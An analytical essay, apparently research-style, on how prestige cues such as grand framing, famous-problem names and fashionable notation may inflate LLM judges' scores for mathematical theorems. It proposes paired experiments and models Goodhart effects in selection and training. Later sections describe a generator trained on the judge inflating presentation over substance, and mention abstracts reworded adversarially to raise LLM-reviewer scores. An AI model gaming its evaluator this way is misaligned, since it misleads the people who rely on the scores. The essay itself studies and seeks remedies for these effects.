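Proof Perplexity does not depend on the prose around a theorem, including any grand framing or mention of a famous problem. Fashionable objects could still raise the result. A step counts as surprising if either score is low, so an unnecessary detour through sheaves might do this by combining objects that rarely appear together in Mathlib. The measure also requires a complete formal proof, so it cannot help choose which open conjecture to work on.

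*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) presents a measure for unproved conjectures. Das rated 18 famous problems about prime numbers from 1 to 10 on six features, and gave the Riemann hypothesis 10 for all six. The method estimates a new conjecture's features by averaging the famous problems' ratings, with more weight on the problems it resembles. The resemblance depends partly on the wording of the text.

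A prestige cue could therefore enter the calculation directly. One feature is the number of known results that assume the conjecture, for which the Riemann hypothesis has 10 and Granville's refinement of Cramér's conjecture has 3. If a new conjecture resembled these two equally and no others, its estimate would be 6.5. If adding Riemann's name changed the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate would rise to

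0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2.

No paper can yet have assumed a new conjecture, so the true number is zero. But a weighted average cannot fall below 3, the lowest rating in the list. For the same reason, the theorem about even integers would get at least 5 out of 10 for how hard it is to prove. The final score depends on how far the six features lie from the average famous problem, so a higher estimate does not always produce a higher score. Even so, the method gives every new conjecture some of the standing of the famous problems it resembles.

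## How to test the effect directly, and what a small bias does to a ranking

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a language model rates the importance of the same theorem with different prestige cues around it. Gangloff's study comes closest, but it did not vary the wording. Gangloff suggests having experts rate matched pairs of results, which "would separate taste from presentation".

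Other recent experiments cover parts of the problem. In *Objects Without Morphisms*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models translate mathematical statements into the vocabulary of neighbouring subfields. They examined whether the translations were faithful, not how a judge would rate them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, in which a model turns a theorem from a recent paper into a plausible but false statement. Other models are then tested on whether they will claim to prove it. This changes the content and keeps the style, which is the opposite of what a test of prestige cues needs.

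### Six versions of each theorem

The test needs trivial, routine and major results. With only trivial ones, a half-point rise in score would be hard to interpret, because nobody would know how many points separate a trivial result from a major one.

Automatic tools can't sort results into these levels. The filter in Porto's system classed n + 0 = n and n ≤ n + 1 as trivial, but it put the statement that n is even exactly when 2 divides n in the same non-trivial class as a statement about coherent sheaves. Several mathematicians should therefore sort the plain versions independently, and the experimenters should drop any result the mathematicians disagree about. The major results should come from papers that appeared after the judge's training data ended, because a judge whose training data includes Fermat's Last Theorem may score it highly however it is worded.

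Each result then needs six versions. The table shows them for a trivial theorem.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | Every multiple of 4 is even. |
| Neutral, longer | Plain text, then "Here a multiple of 4 means any number 4k for which k is an integer." |
| Grand framing | Plain text, then "This fundamental result reveals a profound hierarchy that runs through the whole of number theory." |
| Famous problem | Plain text, then "The result may open a new route to the Hodge conjecture, a central geometric problem." |
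| Fashionable objects | The morphism Spec Z/2Z → Spec Z factors through Spec Z/4Z. |
| Heavy notation | ∀n ∈ Z: (∃k ∈ Z: n = 4k) ⇒ (∃m ∈ Z: n = 2m). |

The three added sentences have 15 words each, so a preference for longer texts would affect them equally. Comparing the neutral version with the plain one measures the effect of length. The last two versions reword the theorem, so the experimenters would have to pad them with neutral remarks to the same length.

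*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) gave models the same statements either as connected prose or under labels such as "HOLD FIXED", with word counts that could differ by at most 3%. Each account also had two independently written wordings, and the main effects had to point in the same direction for every combination of them. A test of prestige cues should likewise use at least two grand sentences per theorem, because a single sentence might owe its effect to one unusual word. Even then, the result would apply to the whole sentence and would not show whether "fundamental" or "profound" caused the effect.

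*From Zero to Hero* (Weiherer and Egger, 2023) presents a satirical system that makes every equation in a paper look more complicated. Its tricks include extra Greek letters, unnecessary integrals and physical constants. An experimenter could use some of these to test the effect of heavy notation, but only if the formula still means the same thing.

### Checking that the content stays the same

A model can write the altered versions, but it may change the theorem. Wang and colleagues studied one way this happens. Authors often rely on their subfield's vocabulary to imply how general a statement is, and rewording it in other terms can lose the restriction. For example, a text on commutative algebra may say "ring" and mean a ring in which ab = ba. The statement that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² holds in every ring is then true, but it is false in a text where rings include rings of matrices.

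The models stated the hypothesis that would prevent such a change in only 21.6% of their rewrites. Human statements included it in 4.2% of cases, but a specialist reading them in their original context can usually fill it in. Wang and colleagues found the problem in every model they tested, though the most capable one broadened statements the least.

Formalising both versions in Lean would catch many of these errors, but proving them equivalent isn't enough. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so Lean would also accept a proof that "every multiple of 4 is even" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. A better check replaces the numbers with variables, so that each version can be true or false. For positive integers m and d, the experimenters would prove that

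every multiple of m is a multiple of d ⇔ Spec Z/dZ → Spec Z factors through Spec Z/mZ.

With m = 4 and d = 2, both sides are true, and with m = 2 and d = 4, both are false. The two wordings are therefore equivalent for every pair of numbers. Theorems without an obvious parameter need a different check, such as showing that one statement turns into the other when Lean replaces each term with its definition.

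Lean can't check the sentence about the Hodge conjecture, because "may open a new route" has no formal meaning. Experts would have to confirm that the added sentences contain no mathematical claim. They should do this before anyone sees the scores, so that a surprising result doesn't affect which pairs they reject.

Other mathematicians should rate the texts for importance, with the same instructions as the model. No one should see the same theorem twice, since that would reveal the purpose of the test. With 88 trivial theorems in six versions and three ratings per text, the experiment would need 1,584 human ratings, or about 80 mathematicians rating 20 texts each. The raters can probably come from different subfields, because in Gangloff's data, weights fitted to a single subfield predicted what its mathematicians singled out no better than weights fitted to all subfields together.

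A much smaller human comparison would leave a lot of uncertainty. In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (LaHue, Burr and colleagues, 2026), one expert scored 15 conjectures that a model had also judged. The correlation was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.85.

### Asking the question in more than one way

The wording of the question can also affect the verdict. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models yes-or-no questions in positive and negative forms, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. Even the most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, contradicted itself in 5.69% of cases on average. Llama models tended to say yes to both forms, while OpenAI's tended to say no to both.

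Ratings may be even more sensitive to the prompt than yes-or-no answers are. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares how often 25 judges gave the same answer to a repeated request and to a reworded one. Rewording reduced agreement by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale, and by no more than 0.057 on the other three. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that changing only the rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. In a separate task, more detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points.

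A general change in leniency does little harm to a paired test. If a stricter prompt takes one point off every text, the difference between two versions of a theorem stays the same. The exception is scores near the end of the scale. LaHue and colleagues' judge gave an average quality score of 0.931 out of 1 when the conjecture generator had the full context, which left little room for a prestige cue to raise it.

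The more important question is whether the prompt changes the effect of the cue, and existing prompts differ greatly in this respect. The rubric in *COMPOSE* (2026), a study of predicting future theorems, rewards specificity, such as "named theorems, explicit constants, specific spaces/operators". It gives the lowest score for mathematical content to text that is "only natural language". Both rules give a judge reason to prefer the version with Spec.

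By contrast, LaHue and colleagues told their judge to "remove fluff", including vague claims of importance, and to check whether a clear mathematical statement remained. Their experiment tested which background information helps a model reconstruct a hidden theorem, so it doesn't show whether this instruction worked. A direct test could compare a neutral question, one that asks how unimportant the result is, and one that includes the instruction to ignore fluff. If the instruction works, the grand sentence will have a smaller effect, while major theorems will still score well above trivial ones.

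### Three measures of the bias

As before, s(c, p) is the score of content c in presentation p, here averaged over repeated calls. Let p₀ be the longer neutral version. For n theorems of the same level, the mean paired change is

D(p) = (1/n) Σ [s(cᵢ, p) − s(cᵢ, p₀)].

Each theorem serves as its own control, so differences in importance between theorems cancel.

The size of D depends on how the judge uses its scale. It is easier to interpret next to the plain-text gap G, which is the average plain score of major results minus that of trivial ones:

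R(p) = D(p) ÷ G.

If trivial results average 2 points, major results average 7, and a sentence of grand framing adds 0.3, then R = 0.3 ÷ 5 = 6%, which means the sentence moves a trivial theorem's score 6% of the way to the average for major results.

The remaining measure, F(p), is the share of pairs in which a trivial result with the cue scores higher than a more substantial result in plain words, with ties counted as half. This share should be compared with the one for trivial results in neutral wording, since a judge will sometimes put them in the wrong order anyway. Suppose routine results average 4, and the scores at each level follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Without the cue, a trivial result beats a routine one in

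Φ(−2 ÷ √2) ≈ 7.9%

of pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 0.3 extra points, the share is Φ(−1.7 ÷ √2) ≈ 11.5%. Against major results, it stays below 0.1%. A small bias can therefore cause many more errors between neighbouring levels without ever making a trivial theorem look like a landmark.

Applying the same measures to the mathematicians' ratings would show whether the judge is miscalibrated or has reproduced a human bias.

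Whole-number scores can hide an effect of 0.3 points. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that coarse scores left 67% of pairs tied across 5,000 sets of four chatbot answers. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, as Gangloff did, would break most ties. The experimenters could also show the judge two versions side by side, in both orders, but this would make the purpose of the test easier to guess.

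### How many theorems the test needs

The number of theorems depends on how much the effect of a cue varies. Suppose the true mean change is 0.3 points and the changes have a standard deviation of 1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, the experiment needs about

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 1 ÷ 0.3]² ≈ 88

theorems. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. This is the number for each level of importance, if the experimenters want a separate answer for each.

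Testing four kinds of cue makes a false positive more likely than testing one. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by four, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.50 and the number of theorems needed to about 124. In LaHue and colleagues' results for 61 theorems, removing one kind of background information lowered the score by a third of a standard deviation, and the 95% interval excluded zero. But after they corrected for six comparisons, the p-value was 0.055, just above the usual threshold.

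Theorems from the same paper also provide less information than theorems from different papers, because they share a subject and an author. If each paper contributes five theorems and their changes have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of theorems grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, from 88 to about 158. Taking one theorem from each paper avoids this increase.

Scoring each text several times can reduce the number of theorems needed. Suppose half the variance in the changes comes from randomness in the judge's answers, and the other half from real differences in how theorems respond to the cue. Averaging five answers per text cuts the total variance from 1 to 0.6, so 53 theorems are enough. Even with unlimited answers per text, the experiment would need 44.

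### Choosing the best of 1,000

A bias that is small on average can have a larger effect at the top of a ranking. Suppose a system scores 1,000 results and keeps the one with the highest score,

S = Q + P,

where Q is the result's importance and P is the effect of its presentation. Let Q and P be independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for Q and 0.5 for P. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured P for theorems.

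The variance of S is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winning score should be about 3.24 × 1.118 ≈ 3.62. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for the true value that one should expect behind a noisy score. Here it is

E[Q | S] = S × Var(Q) ÷ [Var(Q) + Var(P)] = 0.8 S.

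The winner's expected importance is therefore 0.8 × 3.62 ≈ 2.90, compared with 3.24 if the judge ranked results by Q alone. The remaining 0.72 points of the winner's expected score come from presentation. This is 1.45 standard deviations of P, so the winner is typically much better presented than the average result.

The loss of 0.34 matters because better results are rare at this end of the distribution. An unbiased judge would do just as well choosing from only about 320 results, so the bias has the same effect as losing about two-thirds of the candidates.

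This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable when people select for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form "regressional" and notes that Bayesian reasoning should correct it. In this model, that means multiplying each score by 0.8. The correction removes the expected inflation in the winner's score but leaves the order of the results unchanged.

An even weaker bias can strongly affect which results win. Suppose a random half of the 1,000 results contain a grand sentence that adds 0.3 points, and nothing else about presentation matters. Among results with a score of t, those with the sentence outnumber the others by a factor of

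exp(0.3t − 0.045).

Near the middle of the ranking, at t = 0.15, results with and without the sentence are equally common. Around the winning score of 3.4, results with the sentence are about 2.65 times as common as those without it, so a result with the sentence wins about 73% of the time. The winner's expected importance falls only from 3.24 to about 3.20. The system therefore still picks important results, but it is far more likely to pick one with the sentence than an equally important one without it.

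Real judges may do worse than the one in this model, where the correlation between score and importance is 0.89. Landesberg's judge had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. When it chose the best of four answers, it achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. A judge of mathematics could tell major theorems from lemmas across a whole library but be poor at choosing among ten conjectures based on the same paper. Direct comparisons may help. In a separate test by Landesberg with two answers per question, direct comparisons raised the share of the possible improvement from 21.1% to 61.2%.

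### When presentation is not random

In the model, presentation is independent of importance, but mathematicians with weak results have more reason to oversell them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines normally distributed errors that may be correlated with the goal. As long as the goal varies more than the error, selecting for a very high score still selects for the goal.

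With standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the correlation between S and Q can't fall below

√(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87,

however closely overselling follows weakness. The winner's expected importance would then be at least 2.81. If presentation varied more than importance, there would be no such floor, and high scores could even go with less important results.

Rare but large errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors weaken the link between measure and goal only slowly. When very large errors are more common, selecting the highest scores can make the outcome worse. Suppose ten of the 1,000 results happen to contain a phrase that adds five points, and the scores are otherwise accurate. The winner will almost certainly be the best of those ten, with an expected importance of only 1.54.

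### Why a trained generator does worse

Choosing from a fixed list can only exploit differences in presentation that already exist, but a generator trained on the score can create new ones. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether the points come from Q or P, so the generator will tend to increase whichever is easier to raise.

Presentation is usually much easier to improve than the conjecture itself. Baumann and colleagues point out that their single automatic rewrite required no optimisation or hidden instructions and broke no existing conference policy. In the selection model, writing 100 descriptions of one conjecture and keeping the best would add about 2.51 × 0.5 ≈ 1.25 points on average without changing Q.

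A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Let q and r be the generator's improvements in importance and presentation, and suppose that the cost of each grows with its square, so the total cost is aq² + br². For a given budget, the generator gets the highest score when

r ÷ q = a ÷ b.

If importance is ten times as hard to improve as presentation, presentation improves ten times as much and provides 10/11, or about 91%, of the gain in score. When the system only selected from a list, presentation accounted for 20% of the winner's score. The 91% figure assumes that effort grows with the square of the improvement, but the gap between the two figures shows why a test on existing texts could understate the problem in training.

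A rule that accepts only improvements doesn't prevent this, because the judge's scores determine what counts as an improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by e, when the measurement has random error with a standard deviation of e. The system will wrongly accept the change about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement will be too high by 1.53e on average, so the harmful change will look like a gain of about 0.53e. Scoring the revision again would expose many of these mistakes, but it wouldn't expose a consistent bias toward the new wording, because that bias would raise the second score too.

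Heavier optimisation can also push texts outside the range in which the judge was reliable. If the judge's errors were only independent and random, true quality should keep rising with the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that it did not always keep rising, so some other failure was involved. In mathematics, a judge might rate ordinary papers accurately but give very high scores to a dense mixture of famous names and technical terms that no mathematician would write.

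### What each remedy takes away

A remedy should reduce D, the effect of the cues, without reducing G, the gap between major and trivial results. A judge that gives every theorem a 5 has no presentation bias, but it is useless because G is also zero. The six versions can therefore test remedies as well as judges.

Anonymisation is the easiest remedy. Hiding an author's name removes little that bears on a theorem's importance, but hiding a problem's name can remove a lot. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that mathematicians value a proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, and would often treat such a proof as the definitive word on the conjecture. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd n with 3n + 1. If the text says only that the new conjecture implies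 "Problem A", the judge can't tell why the implication matters.

Replacing a problem's name with its full statement keeps the mathematics, but a judge that doesn't recognise the problem may take it for a puzzle about arithmetic. Gangloff argues that a problem's history is part of what makes its solution interesting, because mathematicians value an answer more after waiting decades for it. It would therefore make sense to hide authors' names but keep problem names when the text states a precise connection to the problem.

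Restating results plainly would remove grand framing and unnecessary technical terms. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) provides some evidence for this from peer review, identifying paraphrasing as a partial defence against abstracts that an attacker has reworded to raise their scores. But in mathematics, the rewriter may accidentally broaden the theorem, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. It may also remove the vocabulary that shows which theory the result belongs to, and that connection could be the reason the result matters.

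A standard form, like the one Kambhamettu and colleagues required of their agents, is less drastic because specialists can still use their normal vocabulary. But it leaves unnecessary technical terms in place, so a system could also score a plain restatement and send the result to a mathematician if the two scores differ greatly. The mathematician could then decide whether the technical version was inflated or the plain one had lost something.

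Requiring a proved implication for each claimed link would deal directly with name-dropping. It would rule out the sentence about the Hodge conjecture and keep Ribet's theorem. But it would also have ruled out Frey's suggestion before Ribet proved it, even though the suggestion was well worth pursuing. Many promising links begin as analogies, numerical patterns or incomplete arguments.

Requiring the proof in Lean would exclude even more. *FrontierMath Erdős* warns that a correct argument may be laborious to formalise or depend on standard results that Mathlib lacks. A more flexible rule would let authors include an unproved link if they state the implication precisely and label it as a conjecture. The judge could then score the result with and without the link to show how much the rating depends on the conjecture.

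Another approach is to rely less on the judge's reading of the text. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) proposes evaluating solutions to research-level problems by their consequences. To judge a theorem's importance in a similar way, one could give it to an automated prover and measure how many other results become easier to prove. Grand wording would not help the prover. However, usefulness in proofs is only loosely related to which theorems mathematicians single out. In Gangloff's study, measures of how later proofs used a theorem had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.63, well below the model judge's. A ranking based only on such consequences would favour useful lemmas and miss theorems that mathematicians value for the questions they settle.
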